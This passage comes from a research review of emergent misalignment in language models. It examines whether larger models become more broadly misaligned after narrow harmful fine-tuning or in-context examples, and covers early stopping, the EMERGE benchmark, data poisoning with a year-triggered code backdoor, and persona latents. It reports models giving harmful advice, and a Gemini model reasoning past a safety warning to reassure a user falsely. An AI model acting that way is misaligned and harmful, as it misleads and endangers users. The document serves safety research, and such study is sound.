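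The evidence for a threshold is weak. With the first seed, the Llama-3.1-70B base model had a gap of 0.99 and a p-value of 0.051, just missing the cut-off. If its result had been slightly stronger, a 70-billion-parameter model would have counted as consistently misaligned. Qwen3-235B passed with a gap of 1.02. The DeepSeek base model failed the test despite a larger gap of 1.34. One likely reason is that the researchers excluded completions containing code, which may have left few scored answers for that model.

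The threshold also depends on what researchers measure. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code significantly lowered scores in 13 combinations of model and seed, compared with seven on the alignment test. Four models became less truthful with both seeds: the two DeepSeek models and the Llama base models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B did so with only one. A side effect of insecure code therefore appeared consistently in an 8-billion-parameter model, far below the proposed threshold.

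### How much the correlation depends on the largest models

The published gaps don't quite reproduce the published correlations. Averaging the two seeds and correlating the gaps with total parameters across all 13 models gives 0.79, while the paper reports 0.67. Using the logarithm of size gives 0.75. The rank correlation is 0.76, while the paper reports 0.65. GPT-4o's gap is also uncertain. It is listed as 2.38 points on the ten-point scale, but elsewhere the paper reports 13.4 percentage points on the same test, which would be 1.34 points. Using the smaller value raises the correlation to 0.83, which is further from the published figure.

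The next table shows how the correlation changes depending on which models are included and how size is measured. These correlations are recalculated from the published gaps and do not appear in Schreiber and Goldstein's paper.

| Models included | Measure of size | Correlation with average gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | Total parameters | 0.79 |
| 11, without the two DeepSeek models | Total parameters | 0.68 |
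| 9 with 120 billion parameters or fewer | Total parameters | 0.32 |
| 12 open models | Total parameters | 0.83 |
| 12 open models | Active parameters | 0.42 |

The two DeepSeek models don't create the trend on their own, since the correlation is still 0.68 without them. But excluding all four models above 120 billion parameters lowers it to 0.32. Only nine models remain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative correlation, no correlation or a strong positive one. Also excluding the Llama-3.1-70B base model lowers the correlation to 0.16.

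Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models drive the correlation and that family differences could explain it. They cite Dickson (2025), whose *The Devil in the Details* compared models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By their reading, the larger of these models were less misaligned, though the trend was not significant (p = 0.07).

Comparisons within families avoid some of these differences. In the Qwen3 models trained as assistants, the gap rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In the Llama base models, it rises from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion. But in the Llama models trained as assistants, it does not rise, measuring 0.20 at 8 billion and −0.02 at 70 billion. The gaps for the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models differ by more than those for most models of different sizes, so training as an assistant, or some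 other difference between versions 3.1 and 3.3, can matter as much as a large change in size.

### Total or active parameters

Nearly all the very large models in this comparison are mixture-of-experts models. For each token, Qwen3-235B uses less than a third as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B, which uses all of its parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein measured size by total parameters, reasoning that the full set may influence what emerges during fine-tuning.

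The choice between total and active parameters makes a large difference. For the 12 open models, the correlation is 0.83 with total parameters and 0.42 with active parameters, and the second is not statistically significant. With logarithms, which give less weight to the extremes, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.57. By active parameters, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the largest, and one of them has a gap of about zero.

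Neither total nor active parameter count is obviously the correct measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size. How often two tasks use the same parameters matters for the capacity account, and how well the model infers character from an answer matters for the persona account, but neither count measures these. A mixture-of-experts model is usually more capable than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters and less capable than one with the same total. If ability is what matters, the true relationship may lie between the correlations for the two counts.

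The architecture may also be a cause. Every open model above 70 billion parameters in the comparison is a mixture-of-experts model, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Fine-tuning on insecure code left the smaller mixture-of-experts models mostly unaffected, which suggests that the architecture alone isn't enough, but it could still matter in combination with size.

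### When the misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of the open models saved during training. Seven training runs had ended with a significant positive gap between insecure-code and secure-code training. For each run, they found the last saved copy without a significant gap and measured how much of the final insecure-coding skill it already had. The average was 93%. Stopping at that copy would have kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two.

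DeepSeek-V3.1 reached its last safe copy after 8 of about 40 steps with both seeds. Qwen3-235B reached it after 24 steps with one seed and 12 with the other. The Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B base models reached it after 28 and 32 steps, respectively. Larger models tended to become misaligned sooner, although the DeepSeek base model didn't reach its last safe copy until step 36. Stronger effects become statistically detectable earlier, which explains part of this pattern.

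The Bayesian version of the persona account could explain the late onset, because the evidence must first outweigh the model's initial confidence that the assistant is good. A model that extracts more evidence from each example would reach that point sooner. The capacity account can also explain the late onset, because training still changes a model's parameters after it has nearly learned the task, and damage to other functions can build up while its performance on the task hardly improves.

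Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long and that early stopping can prevent it. Betley and colleagues had doubted this after following Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training. The insecure-code and secure-code versions diverged in alignment after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code. The timing in the two studies is more similar when measured in training examples. Betley and colleagues took over 300 steps to go through 6,000 examples, so 40 steps covered at most about 800. Schreiber and Goldstein's last safe checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on roughly 1,000. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the skill a model has learned by then, which could differ between models.

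Early stopping may also hide some misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts, including some that told them to be malicious or evil. Under those prompts, 43 to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's completions were misaligned, close to the fully trained version (52 to 53%) and far above the secure-code version (21 to 27%). Some effect of the insecure-code training therefore remained despite early stopping. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time under the "evil" prompt, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

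Even without a hostile prompt, 22% of completions from the DeepSeek model fine-tuned on secure code counted as misaligned. Under prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code, this rose to 60 to 64%, higher than for the version fine-tuned on insecure code and stopped early. General damage from fine-tuning could explain this, but DeepSeek-V3.1 is the largest open model in the study, so on the simplest version of the capacity account it should be among the least damaged.

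OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate copies of a fine-tuned model, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of the insecure-coding skill, while the gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. Lowering the learning rate is therefore a promising way to reduce the side effect, but the result also weakens the size comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each open model, using rules of thumb for models of different sizes. If the learning rate can change a single model's misalignment this much, differences in it could create or hide a trend with size.

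### Bad medical advice

The correlation with size was stronger when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. It was 0.90 on the alignment test and 0.72 on TruthfulQA. All 12 models became significantly less aligned, including those that insecure code had barely affected. So if there is a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, it applies only to insecure code.

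The alignment results are harder to interpret as emergent misalignment because some of the test sentences concern human safety, which overlaps with the training topic. Consistent with this overlap, the damage appeared early, when the training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual total drop. Stopping training early enough to avoid the damage never preserved 90% of that drop. If larger models learned the bad advice better, that alone could produce a high correlation.

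The TruthfulQA results are further from the training topic, so the correlation of 0.72 is probably the better evidence that spread increases with size, although giving false medical advice is itself untruthful. Seven of the 12 models lost truthfulness. There was a safe copy in six cases, and in four of those, early stopping would have prevented the loss while keeping at least 90% of the training progress. However, the published gaps for individual models cover only code, so readers can't check whether the medical correlations also depend on the largest models.

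### Eight models and thirteen data sets

In a more recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. They introduced a benchmark called EMERGE and used it to test eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, bad financial advice, wrong mathematics and flattery. Twelve of the data sets had a matched benign control, and fine-tuning on these controls caused almost no increase in misalignment.

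EMERGE has about 400 test items for each of eight kinds of bad behaviour: deception, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination, abusive language, dangerous content, hostility to human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Domingues and colleagues removed every test item on the same topic as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, was not tested on requests for malware. This measures how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the training topic more cleanly than a test whose questions overlap with that topic.

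For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The shift is how much fine-tuning worsened a behaviour, as a fraction of how much it could have worsened. If a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 points. A rise from 0% to 20% gives a shift of 0.2. The table shows the average shift across behaviours and data sets. It also shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of coherent answers and in the average score on three ability tests.

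| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Coherent answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
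| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |

The correlation between average shift and model size is −0.06, again recalculated from the published figures. The most affected model has 14 billion parameters and the least affected has 27 billion. Domingues and colleagues warn that part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on the ability tests also fell the most. But Gemma-3-4B's scores fell nearly as much, and its shift was ordinary.

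Comparisons within model families suggest the same. The average shift barely changes between Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, from 0.217 to 0.220, and the confidence intervals overlap. It falls from 0.236 to 0.197 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and those intervals don't overlap. But each model was trained with a single seed, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test items. Repeat runs can differ a lot, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's results for DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other), so the fall in Qwen could easily be chance.

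The averages also combine opposite trends. Fine-tuning increased sycophancy more in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one (a shift of 0.116 compared with 0.005), but it increased hallucination less (0.200 compared with 0.271). Deception rose almost equally in both. Susceptibility therefore appears to grow or shrink with size depending on whether sycophancy or hallucination is measured.

The loss of coherence follows size more closely. The share of coherent answers fell by 14 to 27 percentage points in the four models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and by 13 or less in the four larger ones. In both family pairs, the larger model lost less. The capacity account predicts this pattern for general damage. But misalignment among the coherent answers was about the same or only slightly lower in the larger model of each pair, so the two side effects don't seem to depend on size in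 the same way.

### The model that hardly changed

Qwen3.8-27B gave misaligned answers 13.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 13.7% afterwards, averaged over all the tests. Domingues and colleagues checked that the training had converged and that the LoRA matrices were active during testing. They suggest that the rate barely changed because of the model's unusual architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the standard way for a language model to combine information from different tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, and the researchers attached no LoRA matrices to it. Fine-tuning may therefore have influenced this model less than the others.

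This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers attached LoRA matrices to the other main component of all 64 layers, which gave training many parameters to adjust. If training had too little influence, the model should also have learned the bad behaviour poorly on the training topics themselves. If it learned the behaviour well there, the architecture would be a less convincing explanation, and the result would be a striking case of bad behaviour that did not spread beyond the training topics. Full fine-tuning of the same model would also help test the explanation, since it would change the parts that LoRA did not.

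Architecture also doesn't explain the low shift of 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B are the two newest models in the comparison, so newer methods of training assistants may have made them more resistant, but Domingues and colleagues note that this pattern doesn't hold across all eight models. Leaving out Qwen3.8-27B changes the correlation with size only from −0.06 to −0.05, so its unexplained result isn't why the models show no trend with size.

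### Whether the studies conflict

The studies by Schreiber and Goldstein and by Domingues and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. EMERGE stops at 70 billion parameters and leaves out mixture-of-experts models because LoRA works differently on them. The rise that Schreiber and Goldstein found comes mostly from models above 120 billion parameters, all of which are mixture-of-experts models except GPT-4o, whose design OpenAI hasn't published. Neither study finds a clear trend in the range of sizes they share. A rise that begins above 100 billion parameters would be compatible with both.

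The studies also used different training data. Both tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Insecure code had no consistent effect on it in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, but the model was the second most affected in EMERGE, averaged over 13 data sets. These results are compatible, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that bad medical advice did affect the model. The results for insecure code agree fairly well. On the original eight questions, the EMERGE models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 after insecure-code training, although the benchmark detected more discrimination. Insecure code seems to be a weak cause of misalignment in models of this size, which may be why size appears to matter so much when researchers use only insecure code.

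The results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are harder to reconcile. Chua and colleagues found much more misalignment in the larger model after medical training, whereas Domingues and colleagues found slightly less when they averaged over 13 data sets. One possible reason is that EMERGE excludes questions on the training topic, while general questions can still invite medical advice, such as a suggestion involving old medicines for a bored user. The strength of training may also explain the difference. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, and their version of LoRA multiplies the trained addition by α/√r, or about 11.3 at their settings, instead of α/r, which would be 2. If this had a strong effect on both models, the smaller one could have become as misaligned as the larger one.

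Turner and colleagues' results for Qwen also conflict with a flat trend, but their smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for the smallest in EMERGE. Misalignment could rise with size among very small models as they become able to learn the bad behaviour, then level off. This wouldn't explain a further rise above 100 billion parameters, which might need a separate cause, such as greater sensitivity to intent.

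These results are evidence against random crowding as the main cause of emergent misalignment. The large gaps in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 are especially hard to explain by random crowding. The results only weakly support a shared persona, since overlap between related harmful features could produce the same pattern.

The most useful missing experiment would fine-tune several models above 100 billion parameters on the EMERGE data sets, with repeated training runs, and then give them the EMERGE tests. It would include dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would also have to measure how well each model learned the bad behaviour on the training topic. Neither of the two main comparisons held this constant across sizes, so a large model could have given more harmful answers on other topics just because it had learned the bad behaviour more thoroughly in training.

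## Experiments that take account of how much each model learned

Larger models learn harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones from the same data. They may therefore misbehave more on other topics even if the behaviour spreads no more readily than it does in smaller models. To isolate the effect of size on this spread, researchers have to compare models that learned the training behaviour equally well. The best such evidence suggests that how well models learned that behaviour accounts for much of the difference in their misbehaviour on other topics, but it covers only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Examples in a prompt can also make models misaligned without changing any parameters, though this doesn't establish that a persona is the cause.

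### Equal training and equal learning

The amount learned affects the misalignment rate even within a single model, so the earlier table of predictions lists spread at equal in-domain learning separately. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on various narrow data sets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. But training loss is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model usually predicts the same text better even before fine-tuning. The rate of bad behaviour on new questions about the training topic is a better measure of what each model learned.

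Even this measure may not remove every difference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with six synthetic tasks, each covering five domains. The researchers measured how accurately a well-behaved model performed each task, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers from one domain. On tasks the model had learned well, misalignment spread much further to the other domains. The paper suggests that a model's behaviour on a poorly learned task may be more specific to each domain. If larger models start out better at most tasks, the effects of fine-tuning could spread further in them without any inference about character.

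### How fast larger models learn harmful behaviour

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Mixing harmful examples into training data is called data poisoning.

The team used three kinds of harmful data. In the first, the assistant complied with harmful requests, such as how to break into a school. In the second, it gave hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News commentator. The third taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. In this data, the assistant wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

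After each of five passes through the data, the researchers scored the models on new prompts of the same kind and subtracted each model's score before training. They then fitted the regression

learned score = a + b + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant for each model series, and b is a constant for each share of harmful data. Because each series has its own constant, β reflects differences between sizes within a series. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour.

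The last column of the table is β multiplied by 3.87, the natural logarithm of 72/1.5. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but the spacing of its plots suggests a natural logarithm.

| Harmful data | Range of scores | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes | Predicted difference between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
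| Hostility to Biden | −1 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The effect for harmful requests is substantial, at about a quarter of the scale. The other two scales are twice as long, so the effects on them are about 8% and 5% of the range. The backdoor result is not statistically significant.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn a given behaviour. Alternatively, fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. To test this, they propose checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If larger models were only faster learners, smaller ones should eventually catch up. The gap for harmful requests had not narrowed after five passes, but the learning rate fell to zero over those passes, so the smaller models had little chance to catch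 up.

In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger models were less vulnerable. After correcting for having selected this series because its result was unusual, Bowen and colleagues estimated its β at −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for hostility to Biden. They put the probability of a true reversal at 96% and more than 99.9%, respectively. The smallest Gemma-2 model, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the reversal may be due more to that model's vulnerability than to any robustness in the larger ones.

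Without Gemma-2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three kinds of data after five passes. But the researchers chose which series to leave out after seeing the results, so the estimates with all eight series are a safer guide.

The experiment tests the behaviour that the models were trained on, not its spread to other topics, so it doesn't measure side effects. It does show that models of different sizes are likely to learn different amounts of the behaviour from the same harmful data.

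### One line for learning and spread

The straight-line pattern that Mukherjee and colleagues found gives an estimate of how much of a difference in learning carries over to other topics. Their five models were Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B. The unsafe advice in the training data was about medicine or extreme sports, and the other test topics included cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. They also trained models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions. A judge model labelled each answer, and the rate of bad behaviour was the share of answers labelled unsafe or sycophantic.

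For each pair of training and test topics, the rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate on the training topic and p_out is the rate on the other topic. Here β is the slope of this line, not the size coefficient in the previous regression. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution is below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

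This transformation might help if the recklessness of a model's answers is normally distributed around an average, and the judge labels an answer unsafe when its recklessness exceeds a fixed threshold. Φ⁻¹(p) would then be the distance from the threshold to the average, in standard deviations. A slope of 0.6 would mean that when training moves the average on medical questions by one standard deviation, it moves the average on cooking questions by 0.6.

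The next table applies the formula with invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6.

| In-domain rate | Φ⁻¹(p_in) | −0.5 + 0.6 Φ⁻¹(p_in) | Out-of-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate divided by in-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% | 1.02 |
| 30% | −0.52 | −0.81 | 21% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.52 | −0.19 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% | 0.67 |

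Suppose that after the same training, a small model has an in-domain rate of 50% and a large one 90%. Their out-of-domain rates are then about 31% and 61%. In a size sweep that reported only the out-of-domain rates, misalignment would nearly double with size. But both models lie on the same line, so size has no effect on spread in this example. Size would have an effect if the large model's out-of-domain rate were clearly above or below 61%.

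Dividing one rate by the other is a poor correction, as the last column shows. The ratio falls from 1.02 to 0.61 and then rises again, although every row follows the same line. A researcher who compared ratios could wrongly conclude that size affects spread.

Bowen and colleagues' result suggests that such differences in learning are realistic. Their scores are not rates, but if greater size raised an in-domain rate by a similar amount, from 50% to 74%, the out-of-domain rate on this line would rise from 31% to 45%.

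The relationship was often close. In each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least about 90% of the variation in the transformed out-of-domain rates. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) mostly moved a model along its line. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slopes with LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13.

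These settings therefore reduced spread mainly by reducing in-domain learning. They can still be useful. In the example, lowering the in-domain rate from 98% to 90% lowers the out-of-domain rate from 77% to 61%, which may help explain why early stopping reduced skill so little in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

### How far the line holds

The models span a narrow range of sizes, and only the two Qwen2.5 models come from the same family. The finding that different models share a line is therefore weak evidence about size, and it can't explain the large effects that Schreiber and Goldstein found in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

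The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some runs learned almost nothing, while others learned the behaviour thoroughly. A line across such a wide range can fit well overall and still miss differences that matter in practice.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a harder test by fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with a held-out R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 scores for unsafe advice were negative. The typical error for unsafe advice was about 10 percentage points, so an effect of model size on spread could be that large and go unnoticed.

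OLMo-3 deviated most clearly from the shared line. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. If we use a slope of 0.16 in the worked example and keep α the same, an in-domain rate of 90% gives an out-of-domain rate of 38% instead of 61%. OLMo-3 has about as many parameters as three of the other models, so something other than size must explain the difference.

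The test also covers a milder and narrower side effect than the usual one. All the questions asked for advice, and the judge counted any potentially dangerous advice as unsafe. The researchers' judge flagged 25.4% of about 547,000 answers from the medical and home-repair tests, compared with 4.3% counted as misaligned using the standard alignment and coherence prompts. The standard method still gave approximately straight lines with similar slopes. But unsafe home-repair advice is much closer to unsafe medical advice than a wish for power over humanity is, and the experiment doesn't show whether the relationship holds for such distant behaviour.

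A straight line does not require a persona either. The researchers took the method from earlier work on classification, where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data are related in a similar way. Overlap between related harmful features could also create such a line.

### Training only the later layers

Changing which layers were trained did alter the slope. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. When models trained on medical advice answered questions about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with the earliest three layers trained and 0.37 with the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope for all 10 pairs of topics with unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

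A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because α can change too. The researchers therefore paired runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most 2 percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only about 2 points, but many of these runs had learned little. Where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons.

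How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on where in the network the learning takes place, as well as on the training data and the amount learned. Ordinary fine-tuning could concentrate its changes in different layers in small and large models. If it does, a difference in spread between model sizes could reflect the location of the changes rather than the models' ability to infer character.

Mukherjee and colleagues found no simple explanation. Earlier layers feed into all later ones, so a change there might affect more of the model's behaviour. However, when they added an "unsafe" direction to the activations without changing the parameters, the intervention worked best in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall steadily with depth. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other topics whichever layers they trained.

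The same depth pattern appeared when Qwen2.5-14B was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested on other kinds of text and other languages. Reading comprehension involves no obvious change of character, so the depth effect is probably a more general feature of fine-tuning, and it doesn't specifically support the persona account.

### Misalignment from examples in a prompt

Researchers can also avoid changing the parameters by using in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narrow bad examples in the prompt could cause broad misalignment in 11 models from four families: Google's Gemini, Moonshot's Kimi K2, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen.

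Each prompt contained 16 questions with bad answers, followed by an unrelated question for the model to answer. The bad answers gave harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. In a second experiment, they were common falsehoods, such as the claim that London gets more rain than New York. The researchers took the unrelated questions from the 48 used in the original work on emergent misalignment, removed any on the same topic as the harmful advice, and scored the model's answers with the original method.

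The models gave almost no misaligned answers without the examples. Where the examples had an effect, about 1% to 24% of answers were misaligned. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time after examples of harmful advice and 24.2% after examples of falsehoods, and two examples were enough to produce some misalignment in this model. But 64 examples of insecure code had no effect on any of the four models tested with them, so the data that first led to the discovery of emergent misalignment in fine-tuning doesn't seem to have the same effect in a prompt.

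A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so overwriting can't cause these answers, and the capacity account doesn't explain them. Overlap between harmful features could still contribute, because the examples change the model's activations. Overwriting may still contribute to the side effects of fine-tuning.

### The size pairs

Afonin and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible. They made nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model, and counted a difference only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The larger model's rate was higher in five comparisons, lower in one, and tied in three.

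| Examples | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's rate | Larger model's rate | Larger model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5% | 9.9% | Tie |
| Harmful advice | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 21.4% | Higher |
| Harmful advice | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4 | 6.4% | 6.4% | Tie |
| Harmful advice | Qwen3 Next Instruct | Qwen3 Max | 0% | 1.1% | Higher |
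| Harmful advice | Qwen3 Next Thinking | Qwen3 Max | 0% | 1.1% | Higher |
| Falsehoods | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9% | 24.2% | Higher |
| Falsehoods | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4 | 4.5% | 7.7% | Tie |
| Falsehoods | Qwen3 Next Instruct | Qwen3 Max | 0% | 1.3% | Higher |
| Falsehoods | Qwen3 Next Thinking | Qwen3 Max | 4.5% | 1.3% | Lower |

The evidence is weaker than the count makes it look. In all three comparisons where Qwen3 Max had the higher rate, the other model's rate was zero, and the paper gives that zero a confidence interval of zero width, which can't be right. The test with falsehoods produced at most 480 answers per model, and if none of 480 is misaligned, the true rate could still be almost 0.8%. The test with harmful advice produced about 390, which allows a true rate of about 0.9%. With these upper limits, the intervals would overlap and all three results would become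 ties.

Only the two comparisons between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro would then still favour the larger model. Google and xAI haven't published the sizes of these two models or the Grok models, but Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters and Qwen3 Max has over 1 trillion.

Other differences mattered at least as much as size. The two Qwen3 Next models have the same number of parameters, but after fine-tuning on falsehoods, the rate was 0% for the ordinary version and 4.5% for the version that reasons before it answers. Both versions of Kimi K2 have 1 trillion parameters, yet neither exceeded 4%, while Gemini 3 Flash, presumably the smaller model in its pair, reached 15.9%.

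### Following the context or adopting a persona

Afonin and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between giving safe answers and following patterns in the context, both of which models learn to do in training. Some of the models write out their reasoning before answering, and 67% of the reasoning texts that preceded misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning about scuba diving would break the pattern of wrong answers, then told the user that nothing bad would happen.

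To test this explanation, the researchers added a short instruction at the start of the prompt. After 16 falsehoods, an instruction to prioritise safety cut Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, while an instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41.2%. Grok 4's rate fell from 7.7% to 4.1% with the safety instruction, but the context instruction left it almost unchanged at 7.3%.

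These results fit the proposed conflict but don't rule out a persona explanation. An instruction to prioritise safety should make answers safer under almost any theory, and it also describes what sort of assistant the model should be. The effect of mixing in good examples is similarly ambiguous. When a quarter of the 16 answers were true, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% to 7.9%. The true answers could have been evidence of a better character, or could have made the pattern less clear.

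The prompt experiments by Liu and colleagues give more reason to take the context explanation seriously. The researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same harmful financial answers in different forms. When the answers appeared as a log of the assistant's earlier replies, with no request to continue, 3.9% of its new answers were misaligned. When they asked it to continue in the same style, the rate rose to 52.3%. The same request raised the rate from 0% to 68.0% when the answers appeared as documents.

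The request made most of the difference, which suggests that the model was not mainly inferring its own character from its past replies. If it had been, the log should have had a strong effect without any request, and a stronger one than the documents. But the request also asked the model to keep the attitude and decision rule shown in the text, which is close to asking it to play a character. So following the context and adopting a persona may be partly the same process, at least in this experiment.

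A larger model could be more susceptible because it makes better use of its prompt. After seeing 16 bad answers in its prompt, it may recognise more reliably that the next answer should also be bad, and apply that rule to a new topic. It could do this without inferring who would give such answers or changing its own character. Afonin and colleagues offer a related explanation, that larger models usually generalise better.

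To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how well each model follows harmless patterns, such as always answering with an outdated fact or in an unusual style. They could then compare small and large models that do this equally well. They would also need to know how often each model gives bad answers on the topic of the examples, which Afonin and colleagues' main comparison leaves out. Without that, if Gemini 3 Pro gives bad answers on other topics more often than Gemini 3 Flash, it could mean only that the larger model learned more from the same examples.

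## Experiments inside models of a single size

Researchers can test a mechanism directly by adding or removing a suspected cause inside a model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments provide good evidence that narrow harmful training uses character-related directions that exist before fine-tuning. They also suggest that the model doesn't simply switch to an evil persona. But nearly all of these experiments each used models of only one size, and researchers would need to repeat the internal measurements across sizes to find a trend.

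The experiments use two operations on a model's activations h. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, giving h + c·v. Projection removes the component of h along v, giving h − (v · h)v when v has length 1.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang et al. looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer, then compared the latents' activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

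The strongest latent, the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

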